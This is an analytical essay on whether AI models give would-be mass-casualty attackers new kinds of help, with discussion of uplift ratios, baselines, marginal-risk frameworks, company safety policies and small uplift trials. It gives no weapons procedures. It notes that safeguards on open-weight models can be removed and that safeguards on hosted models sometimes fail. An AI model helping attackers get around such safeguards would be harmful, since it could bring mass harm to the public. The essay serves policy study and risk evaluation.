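# Does AI give would-be mass-casualty attackers a new kind of help, or only more of the help they already had?

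## The question and the terms it uses

People who set out to kill many others need some know-how, and they have long found it in manuals, in textbooks and on the internet. Since 2023, researchers, governments and AI companies have argued over whether chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude only make would-be attackers somewhat faster and better informed, or let them do things that were out of reach before. Some argue that the information was always available. Others argue that a chatbot offers more than a library does, because it acts like a patient expert who takes every question.

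Early sceptics argued that a chatbot could give bad actors nothing they couldn't already find with a search engine, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian still hold a milder version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief for the think tank CSIS. According to HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*, they expect AI to strengthen existing trends in terrorism more than to create new forms of it, though they note in the brief that public debate often assumes AI will enable catastrophic attacks.

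Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, thinks the search-engine comparison misses something. He told Transformer there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing a question and getting the whole answer assembled, and searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, makes a similar claim about the research that extremist groups can do. An earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), is more specific about what the difference might be. A language model can combine many sources and explain the result to a non-expert. It can also bring up things the user did not know to ask about, which no library does. But the paper left open whether the models of 2023 taught better than a search engine.

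The two sides often have different attacks, attackers and alternatives to AI in mind. The phrase "a new kind of help" could also mean that AI allows a harm nobody could cause before, lets people succeed who otherwise never could, raises the risk in a sudden jump, or defeats controls that used to work.

### What the software does

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. You type a question in ordinary words and it writes an answer. You can then ask what a term meant, or describe what went wrong and ask why. A search engine returns a list of pages that you have to read and judge yourself. The model does much of that work for you, though not always well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists fabricated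 information and misleading advice among the common failures of current systems. Beginners will have difficulty noticing these errors.

Safeguards are the measures developers take to stop a model from causing harm. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add filters that check what users send and what the model produces. Safeguards have improved, but Bengio and colleagues report that they still fail some of the time.

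They also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model produces, so anyone can download the model and run or alter it on their own machines. The developer cannot recall the model, see what people do with it, or prevent them from removing its safeguards. So a finding about the safeguards on a company's chatbot may not hold for an open-weight model of the same ability.

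An AI agent is a system that not only answers questions but also uses other software, creates files, acts on the web and delegates subtasks, with little or no human oversight. Agents matter here partly because of biological design tools, which are separate programs that scientists use to predict or propose the structure of proteins. An untrained person will usually get lost in one of these tools. An agent that can run the tool and explain the output in plain language removes some of that difficulty, though how much is unclear.

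### From dozens of deaths to millions

A mass-casualty attack is an attack meant to kill or injure many people. Such attacks range from those that kill dozens, through those that kill hundreds or thousands, to those that could kill millions. Guns, bombs and vehicles have been enough to kill dozens. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo carried out a chemical attack in Tokyo that killed 14 people and severely injured 50 others, by Transformer's count. It might have killed hundreds or even thousands if the group had managed what it originally planned. No terrorist has come close to killing millions. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

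An argument can hold for attacks that kill dozens and fail for attacks that kill millions. Someone who wants to kill dozens can often get the means already, so it is plausible that AI adds little. Nobody can simply buy the means to kill millions, so the same claim needs a separate defence for attacks on that scale. Likewise, proof that a chatbot had helped somebody plan a shooting would be very weak evidence about whether AI could help somebody cause a pandemic.

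There are also fewer past cases to study as the scale of attack increases. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether lack of knowledge is what has held people back. Estimates for the largest attacks therefore rely far more on reasoning and experiments than on past cases. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the American government and AI industry have focused on the most dangerous possibilities and risk overlooking the most probable ones. That warning about priorities is fair, but it does not establish how likely the worst attacks are.

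### Uplift and what it is measured against

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other help available to them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

"Without AI" here includes web search and other ordinary tools. A U of 1 means the model made no difference, and a U of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If a person could not have done the task without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a flag for "novel capability", a qualitative boundary at which AI has turned an incapable person into a viable threat.

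A rise from zero successes to some is about as close as numbers come to showing a difference in kind, but a zero in a small study doesn't prove that people can't do the task unaided. If thirty people attempt a task unaided and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Researchers estimate uplift by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the ordinary tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists these "uplift studies" among its priorities, aiming to keep weapons-relevant capabilities from novices. Law, treaties and prudence rule out most tests on real weapons work, so the studies often use harmless tasks that resemble it, and how closely they do is a matter of judgement.

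The baseline is the source of help that an AI model is compared with. It might be the internet, a human expert or an older model, and the answer can depend on which is chosen. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. A new model might help an attacker much more than a 2023 search engine would, but hardly more than last year's chatbot.

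Marginal risk is the risk that a technology or a release adds to what exists without it. It depends not only on uplift, which concerns a person doing a task, but also on how many people try and how often somebody stops them. Like uplift, it is measured against a baseline, and developers do not all use the same one (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026), so two companies that both report a low marginal risk may mean different things.

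Percentages can mislead here as well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The uplift ratio has the same weakness, since U = 2 whether the chance rises from one in a million to two in a million or from one in ten to two in ten.

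Much of the argument concerns novices, people without training in the relevant field. Studies differ in whom they count as a novice, and this matters because novices vary in ability. A gifted student of another subject and a person who left school at sixteen are both novices in virology, but the student would probably get further.

Novices lack, among other things, tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from a teacher and that written instructions do not fully convey. For example, a baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, and a recipe only approximates this. Laboratory work requires a lot of tacit knowledge. Götting suspects that some of it only seems impossible to write down, because people need years of experience to retain so many scattered details, while a model can retain them without that experience. If he is right, a model could supply the tacit knowledge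 needed to work out why something failed, but not the manual skill.

### Attackers, and what an attack requires

Most people picture a mass-casualty attacker as a lone individual. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties who acts alone and has no particular expertise or resources.

An organised group can pool money and divide the work. Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example, though an extreme one. Bergen (2026) puts its following in the tens of thousands, and its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Its biological weapons efforts still failed, which Bergen takes as a reason to doubt that al-Qaeda could ever have carried out a large attack with such weapons.

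A well-resourced or state-backed team has salaried specialists, proper laboratories and years to work, and a state-backed team doesn't have to fear the police. Little about such teams is public. Bengio and colleagues note that data on how state actors use AI is often classified, so open research provides better information about novices than about professionals.

These types describe an attacker's organisation and resources, not their skill. A disgruntled virologist, for example, may act alone. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than novices. It is still disputed whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or mainly brings in unskilled ones.

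A mass-casualty attack requires knowledge, physical execution and intent. Knowledge means knowing what to do, including when something goes wrong. Physical execution covers getting equipment and materials, doing the work by hand, organising any helpers and not getting caught. Intent means wanting to carry out the attack and continuing to want to despite setbacks.

A chatbot most directly provides knowledge. But *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) lists the skill to carry out complex procedures among the main barriers for novices, and some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues also include equipment and regulated materials.

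Writers disagree about how much a shortage of intent limits mass-casualty attacks. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that capability has held extremists back more than motivation has, because wanting to cause mass harm takes no special knowledge. Batalis points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Having the skills, she says, does not necessarily translate into wanting to use them. Both can be right, since there may be many people with the motive and many with the training but very few with both. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, fears that AI will give people with the motive the ability they lack. He writes that a powerful model for rent "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average)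 people".

Since an attack needs all of these things, its chance of success is roughly the chances of each multiplied together. In an invented example, a determined person might have a one in ten chance of learning enough and a one in a thousand chance of carrying out the work. If AI made the learning certain and changed nothing else, the overall chance of success would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. That is a tenfold uplift, but the attacker would still fail 99.9 per cent of the time. How alarming this is depends on how many people try and how many would die if one of them succeeded.

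### How the worry arose

The current debate goes back to a classroom exercise at MIT, which Soice, Rocha and colleagues described in June 2023 in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of three or four non-scientists had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help non-experts cause a pandemic. Soice and colleagues warned that if such models went unchecked, far more people would become capable of killing tens of millions. They also described the work as a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". All three groups had chatbots, so there was no comparison group with which to measure uplift, and the participants had already heard experts discuss the subject. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released at least one model with extra safeguards against help with biological or chemical weapons.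 Bengio and colleagues describe these steps as precautionary. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they lacked definitive evidence that their models had reached the level of danger described in their own policies, though Anthropic added that it could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence.

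## What it would mean for AI's help to differ in kind

### Degree, kind and threshold

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler defined the distinction in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), his book on whether humans differ from other animals in kind or only in degree. He later restated the definitions in *Intellect* (reprinted 2020). Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, like two runways of different lengths. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates don't.

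Adler called some differences in kind superficial, meaning that an underlying difference of degree explains them. For example, you can walk on ice but not on water, yet both consist of the same molecules, moving differently. Judith Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, quotes his definition: one thing lies above and the other below a "critical threshold in a continuum of degrees". A radical difference in kind is one that no such threshold explains. Adler believed that the human intellect created such a difference, but he hesitated to name another in nature because he expected somebody to find a difference of degree beneath it.

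If AI's help to attackers differs in kind, the difference is almost certainly superficial in this sense. A chatbot explains more than a library does, works faster, and takes narrower questions, but these are all differences of degree. A superficial difference can still matter, as the one between ice and water does to someone crossing a lake. So even if AI offers only more of the same help, that doesn't settle the question, because enough of it might carry a would-be attacker over a threshold.

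Adler also recognised merely apparent differences in kind, which are large differences of degree with no intermediate cases at hand. A large uplift over a pre-AI baseline can look like a difference in kind until one also considers the models released in between.

Economos complained that a difference in kind is a weaker notion than it sounds. A man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and every physical object differs radically from every other, if only because no two can share a location. By that standard, any new tool gives a new kind of help. Anyone who claims that AI does so has to name the new property and explain why it matters for mass-casualty attacks.

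### Four tests

Each of the four meanings of "a new kind of help" names such a property and can serve as a test.

Under the new-outcome test, AI's help differs in kind if it allows a harm that nobody could cause before, however skilled or rich. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) choose which attacks to model by looking for such cases separately from those in which AI makes attacks better or more frequent. Suppose a state laboratory used AI to build a weapon more destructive than any that exists. The outcome would be new, but the number of actors able to cause mass casualties would not grow, because the laboratory could already do so without AI.

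Under the new-actor test, AI's help differs in kind if it lets people succeed who could not have done so with any realistic effort. Help that let an amateur repeat what a government programme had managed fifty years earlier would pass this test but fail the new-outcome test. Company safety policies are mostly written with the new-actor test in mind. Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, pictures it as a ladder and a gate. The rungs are money, expertise, equipment and helpers, and AI can add some of the missing ones. The gate is the height at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given person, and a novice and a state start at very different heights. An added rung is a difference of degree unless it brings the person to the gate, in which case it is a difference in kind.

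The jump test requires a small gain in assistance to produce a disproportionate rise in risk. A person who gets each step of a twenty-step job right 80 per cent of the time completes the whole job about 1 per cent of the time. If help raises his success at each step modestly, to 90 per cent, he completes the job 12 per cent of the time, more than ten times as often. But he could sometimes do the job before, and so could others, so neither the outcome nor the actor is new.

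The risk to the public can also rise gradually even when AI makes a difference in kind to individual attackers. If abilities vary smoothly across the population, each better model might bring a few more people up to the level an attack requires. Each of those people would go from being unable to carry out an attack to being able to.

Under the new-defences test, AI's help differs in kind if controls that used to work no longer do. Murray and colleagues give a general version from cybersecurity, where models might overcome previously sufficient defences by making attacks faster and broader. For example, a bank's fraud desk that can check fifty suspicious calls a day will cope with forty but not with four thousand, even if the same people are using the same tricks to steal the same sums.

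### Multiplying the chances

Murray and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying how often people start an attack, how likely the whole sequence of steps is to succeed, and how much harm follows if it does. The chances of the single steps multiply too, as those of knowledge, execution and intent do. Take an attack with four unnamed steps, A to D, and invented chances:

P = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0006

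Six attempts in 10,000 succeed, a total chance of 0.0006. If AI made step A certain, the total would only double, to 0.0012. If AI raised the chance of success at step C tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2, the total would rise tenfold, to 0.006. No chance can exceed 1, so improving one step can multiply the total by at most 1 divided by that step's old chance.

| Step | Old chance | Most that help with this step alone can multiply the total by | Total if the step becomes certain |
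|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.0012 |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.02 | 50 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.002 |

Even if step C were certain to succeed, 97 attempts in 100 would still fail. And a chatbot's impressive answer may be about a step like A, which half the people who tried would have managed anyway.

When AI helps with several steps, the gains multiply. Doubling the chance of success at each of the four steps raises the total chance sixteenfold, to 0.0096. Studies that test one step at a time could miss that combined rise. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and they give a fivefold uplift as an example. A study sized to detect a fivefold uplift on one step could easily miss a doubling.

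If the chance at one step is zero, the total chance is zero and no ratio exists. Even slight help with that step takes the person from no chance to some chance, which is a change in kind under the new-actor test, but only if every other step is possible for them. Someone who can do neither B nor C gains nothing from learning B, though a trial of B alone would still show a striking result.

It is also hard to establish that someone's chance of carrying out an attack without AI was truly zero. Most people could in principle retrain for ten years, which is why the new-actor test refers to realistic effort. And raising someone's chance from zero to one in a billion would be a change in kind but would add almost no danger.

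### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the overall chance of success only if the steps are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose one person in ten has the skill for both of two steps and the other nine can do neither. Each step has a success rate of 10 per cent, so multiplying gives 1 per cent, but 10 per cent of people would succeed at both. The correct method is to multiply the chances of success at each step given success at the earlier ones. Someone who has completed the earlier steps is probably more capable than average and should have better odds at the next one.

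Murray and colleagues let the chance of later successes depend on earlier ones, and their method can include a shared cause, such as skill, as a separate factor. They acknowledge leaving out one likely connection, between the chance of success and the number of people who try. If AI makes attacks more likely to work, more people might attempt them, and a calculation that holds the number of attempts fixed would then give too low a result.

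Retries also change the calculation. A person who can attempt step C fifty times, with a 2 per cent chance each time, succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Help with C could then raise the chance of success by a factor of at most about 1.6, rather than 50, and AI would mostly save such a person time. In practice, few people can make fifty attempts, since each takes money and effort and adds to the risk of discovery. Somebody who doesn't understand why an attempt failed may also just repeat the mistake, so help in understanding failures could matter a good deal.

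An attacker may also have more than one route to the same harm. If the routes are independent and the attacker can try them all, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of their chances of failure. If a second route works one time in a hundred, doubling the four-step route's chance of success from 0.0006 to 0.0012 raises the overall chance only from about 1.06 to 1.12 per cent. An attacker with an easier option therefore gains little from help with a hard one, unless the hard one would kill far more people.

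Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, thinks people misuse this kind of arithmetic so often that he named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. By the time Trump had cleared four of them, the same arithmetic implied 25 per cent, while prediction markets put his chances at 74 per cent. Silver had probably not considered that a candidate who cleared the first four hurdles would be more likely to clear the rest. Yudkowsky adds that people overlook alternative routes and dislike giving extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps will make anything look impossible, as when ten steps at 50 per cent each come to less than one in a thousand.

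Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimates on an unrelated subject. Kaufman replied that he had made his probabilities conditional, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. He has a point, because the method is sound if the inputs are. But when a sceptic multiplies ten middling guesses about would-be attackers, the result depends mostly on how many steps he thought of.

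### Ratios, absolute increases and people over a bar

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025) tried to estimate risk from the kind of test results companies publish. He assumed that AI made an additional 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates able to do the laboratory work for one type of biological attack, and also helped with the planning. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise nearly sevenfold, from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent, an increase of less than one percentage point.

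Righetti's third way of stating the change, as about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, is more informative because it includes how bad the event would be. All these figures are very uncertain. His 90 per cent range for the probability with AI help runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, and the bottom of that range equals his central estimate without the help. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates went from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

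Whether uplift is measured as a ratio or as an absolute increase also affects which attackers look most worrying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that states and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms in their hands. In an invented example, AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.0006 to 0.006 and a professional team's from 0.2 to 0.3. The novice's chance rises tenfold and the team's only 1.5-fold, but the team's increase of 0.1 is almost twenty times the novice's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting results separately for each type of user, which would at least make this difference visible.

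An average gain in test scores also doesn't show how many people became able to do the real task, so a smaller gain can be far more dangerous than a larger one. Suppose a hundred novices each score 40 out of 100 on a test, and only people who score at least 80 could do the real task. If AI raises everyone to 50, the average goes up by 10 points, but still nobody can do the task. If AI instead raises ten people to 90 and does nothing for the rest, the average goes up by only 5 points, but ten people can do the task.

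The thresholds in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) are criteria that a study's results have to meet, not a level of ability that people have to reach. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The researchers, from Amazon and a firm called Nemesys Insights, had non-experts write attack plans with a model or with ordinary internet search, and had specialists score the plans without knowing which of the two the writers had used. They call uplift "material" if at least one score improves by at least 10 per cent of its scale and the difference is statistically significant, both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an old one.

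The size requirement compares group averages. In the example of the hundred novices, the harmless improvement of 10 points would meet it, but the dangerous improvement of 5 points would not. A requirement of this kind can therefore miss a talented minority, although the example is extreme and the study used many scores, some of which might pick up what others miss.

Gupta and colleagues also have a side criterion, which is met if specialists rate at least 10 per cent of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level. All four weapon categories met it, while only one met the main criterion for material uplift. But the side criterion covers only plans written with the model, so it can't show how many people reached that level because of the model. A direct measure would set the threshold in advance, count the people above it in the groups with and without the model, and take the difference.

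Their scoring rules fit the chain model better. Specialists scored each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded, which gives the conditional chances that the model multiplies, and then judged the plan as a whole. But these are opinions about written plans that nobody carried out.

### Is the dispute only about words?

A critic could fairly object that "realistic" effort and a "disproportionate" rise are vague terms, so people who agree on every fact about chatbots could still disagree about whether the help is new in kind. Official documents have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one policy 25 per cent for how well it quantified its thresholds, because two of them depended on "material uplift" with no figure for how much uplift was material. Amazon's policy uses that phrase, and the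 10 per cent rule of Gupta and colleagues is in effect a late attempt to supply the figure.

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what an expression means. His standard example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, and his friends argue over whether he has gone round the squirrel. Their disagreement ends once they settle what "going round" means.

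Some of the argument about AI is only about words. Someone who says that chatbots are qualitatively different from search engines and someone who says that they strengthen existing trends may expect the same attacks. But if both sides stopped using the phrase "in kind", they would still disagree about questions of fact: whether untrained people can do things with a model that they can't do without one, how many such people there are, and whether existing controls would stop them. The distinction can also be meaningful without a sharp boundary, just as some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

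A subtler version of the objection is that capability has no natural thresholds. Economos wondered whether differences in kind depend on the model one uses to describe things, and for attackers they seem to. We can describe an attacker's capability with a yes or no (whether he can do something) or with a number (how long it would take him). *A Call for a Quantitative Report Card for AI Bioterrorism* recommends treating capability as a "cost metric" instead of a binary property. This is probably the best short statement of the view that AI's help differs only in degree. It also answers the point that a terrorist could eventually have found everything through Google Scholar, since that search could take a great deal of time and effort.

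But people attempt a task only if they have the patience and money for it. Nobody would study for twenty years in order to commit a massacre, though somebody might study for six months. So there is still a threshold, and because patience and money vary from person to person, it will look blurred across a population even where it is sharp for each individual.

The four tests lead to different policies, which is the best reply to the charge that the distinction is merely verbal. If AI makes new outcomes possible, governments have to prepare for harms with no precedent and watch the most capable laboratories, and keeping novices away from chatbots does little. If AI brings in new actors, there is reason to limit what the general public can get from a model and to guard whatever those actors still lack. If risk can jump, a small upgrade to a model needs testing as carefully as a large one, and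 waiting for early signs of trouble is unwise. If a defence has failed, somebody has to repair or replace it, whoever the attackers are. If AI passes none of the tests, the sensible response is probably more of the existing policing and public health work, in proportion to the added risk. Musheno recommends that safeguards target the specific barrier AI is weakening, which requires first working out which barrier that is.

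Chalmers accepts that words matter where laws and contracts depend on them, and a company's safety policy is similar. If the policy requires extra safeguards once a model gives "material uplift", when the company must act depends on what "material" means. Even a somewhat arbitrary numerical threshold is better than none.

### When a difference of degree matters more

None of the tests measures how many people will die. Suppose AI gives untrained individuals a one in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack that had been impossible for them, ten of them try each year, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. That help differs in kind, and it adds ten expected deaths a year. Suppose AI also doubles an organised group's chance of success, from one in ten to two in ten, and one such group each year attempts an attack that would kill 1,000 people. This help differs only in degree, but it adds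 a hundred expected deaths a year.

AI could also increase harm without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats the number of attackers and how often they attack separately from the chance that an attack works. If AI saves the same people enough time to try three times as often, and their attempts are otherwise unchanged, expected harm triples.

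The comparison between individuals and groups depends heavily on how many people the attack would kill. If the individuals' attack would kill a million people instead of 10,000, it adds a thousand expected deaths a year, ten times as many as the groups' attacks. When an attack could kill that many people, even a one in 10,000 chance is too high to dismiss, and no trial of ordinary size could distinguish it from zero.

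## Compared with what: the internet, human experts and other AI models

Any estimate of uplift depends on what the person would have used instead of the model. Suppose 10 in 100 novices complete a difficult task with a newly released model. The table gives invented figures for how many would have completed it with other help, and the resulting uplift ratios.

| Other help | Successes in 100 | Uplift from the new model |
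|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 2 | 5 |
| A good textbook | 4 | 2.5 |
| An expert at their side | 40 | 0.25 |
| Last year's model | 8 | 1.25 |
| A rival's open-weight model | 10 | 1 |

A researcher could truthfully report that this model gives fivefold uplift, or that it gives none.

### What each comparison makes AI look like

AI looks most like a new kind of help when it is compared with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues specified a "traditional" search engine for their comparison group. The word "traditional" matters because many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the links. If a study's comparison group can use those answers, the study is partly comparing AI with AI and will understate what AI has changed.

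AI models have a smaller advantage over textbooks than over search engines. A good textbook puts the material in order and an editor has checked it, so the reader has less searching and judging to do than with a search engine. Unlike a textbook, a model can answer questions when the reader is stuck, as a tutor would, but it seems less reliable.

The right baseline for judging a chatbot's help depends partly on the attacker. A chatbot seems a weak substitute for a good human expert, who notices mistakes that the novice didn't think to mention and can do the work himself. But most lone attackers have no expert to ask, since experts cost money, may refuse and may call the police. Their real alternative is the internet, and a model that supplied even half of what an expert does could be a large gain for them. Aum Shinrikyo, however, had its own scientists, so the same model might have given it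 little new information.

Developers routinely compare a new model with last year's. OpenAI, for example, named GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main point of comparison for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This baseline makes almost any release look like a modest improvement, though it is good for catching a sudden jump between releases.

A new model seems to add nothing if the baseline is a rival's open-weight model of equal ability. Such a rival usually appears soon. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for releasing open-weight models in tiers based on demonstrated safety, these models catch up with closed systems in only a few months.

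The choice of baseline can also decide the result of the new-actor test. Someone might be unable to do a task with the tools of 2021 or the chatbots of 2023, but able to do it with a model of 2026. Compared with the tools of 2021, AI has made a difference in kind to him. If each model is compared with the previous one, only the release that first enabled him to do the task made that difference. Later releases seem to offer more of the same help, because he could already do the task.

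### The marginal-risk framework

The usual reference for this way of thinking is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a position paper from February 2024, when the American government was preparing a report on open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much such models add to the risk of misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. The 25 authors came from universities, non-profits and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open models.

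They wanted to correct a particular habit. Researchers would show that an open model could produce accurate information about something dangerous, and readers would conclude that the model was dangerous. But the same information was often on the internet. The paper borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and set out six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
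2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study lacked four of the six steps, including any account of the existing risk and any evidence that open models add to it. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models have increased the risk.

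The framework doesn't always favour the developer. It gave a low marginal risk for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. It gave a considerable marginal risk for faked sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people with no skill make them, and the defences were poor. This second case is close to the new-actor test, and it shows that the marginal risk can be considerable even when the harm was already possible.

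Kapoor and colleagues admitted that their framework has several limits. It offers no way to weigh benefits against risks, so it can't be used to decide whether to release a model, and it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a danger. They found that research in 2024 was too thin to characterise the marginal risk for biological weapons, which is easy to misreport as a finding that the risk was low.

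A harsher complaint is that people can use marginal accounting to excuse their contribution to a shared danger. Suppose four companies each have an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 94 per cent. Without the fourth company it would be 87.5 per cent, so the fourth can say that it adds only about six points, even though it has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster itself. In fairness, Kapoor and colleagues mainly asked about open models as a class, and a developer that subtracts the risk created by its competitors goes a step further than they did.

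### How company policies fix the baseline

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if, among other things, it gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This is in effect a pre-AI baseline, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It is also a demanding baseline because it assumes "unlimited access", while few real novices make full use of everything that was on the internet in 2021.

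OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, repeats the reference to 2021. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document also gives examples that use other baselines. A model at the lowest tier offers little advantage over search engines or public information. A model at the next tier can give a non-specialist something like direct contact with an expert, which the open internet and manuals would not easily provide.

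OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that existing tools could not produce the outcome at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost. This definition combines several of the questions in this dispute. A harm at a new scale could pass the new-outcome test, and one by a new kind of actor could pass the new-actor test, but a harm that has only become cheaper may differ only in degree.

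So OpenAI measures a model's abilities against a fixed point in the past. Its safeguards are another matter. If a rival releases a model at the High level or above without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it:

- confirms rigorously what the rival has done,
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledges the change publicly, and
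- stays more protective than the rival and shares information to back that up.

Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the update, and contrasted it with OpenAI's earlier promise to release nothing above "medium risk". Several experts praised OpenAI for publishing the framework at all.

Other companies had similar clauses. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. Under its policy at that date, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk "would be small". It would then also press the American government to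 regulate. Microsoft assessed how much a model helped beyond currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, which may or may not include other models.

Meta's test was the hardest to meet, because a model was critical only if the attack in question "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, almost no model could qualify once another of similar ability existed. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

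### The Beam trial

Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model "Limited" for biological weapons. The company gives a model that rating if, "relative to comparable open-weight models", it does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or widen the range of threats.

As part of the evidence, Reflection ran a small trial comparing Beam with one of them, Kimi K3. An outside firm recruited people with no scientific education and no schooling beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, under aliases that hid which model was which. An eleventh person in one group didn't finish, and the company left that person out. Each participant had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical biological task with no help except the model, and a specialist scored the plans. The trial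 had no comparison group that used only the internet.

The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Nearly all of that gap came from one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. Eight of the other nine Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero.

Reflection AI acknowledged that the difference wasn't statistically significant, that the trial covered only one threat, and that nobody did any laboratory work, so it couldn't test hands-on skill, access to materials or whether a plan would work. The company treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several. It still concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift.

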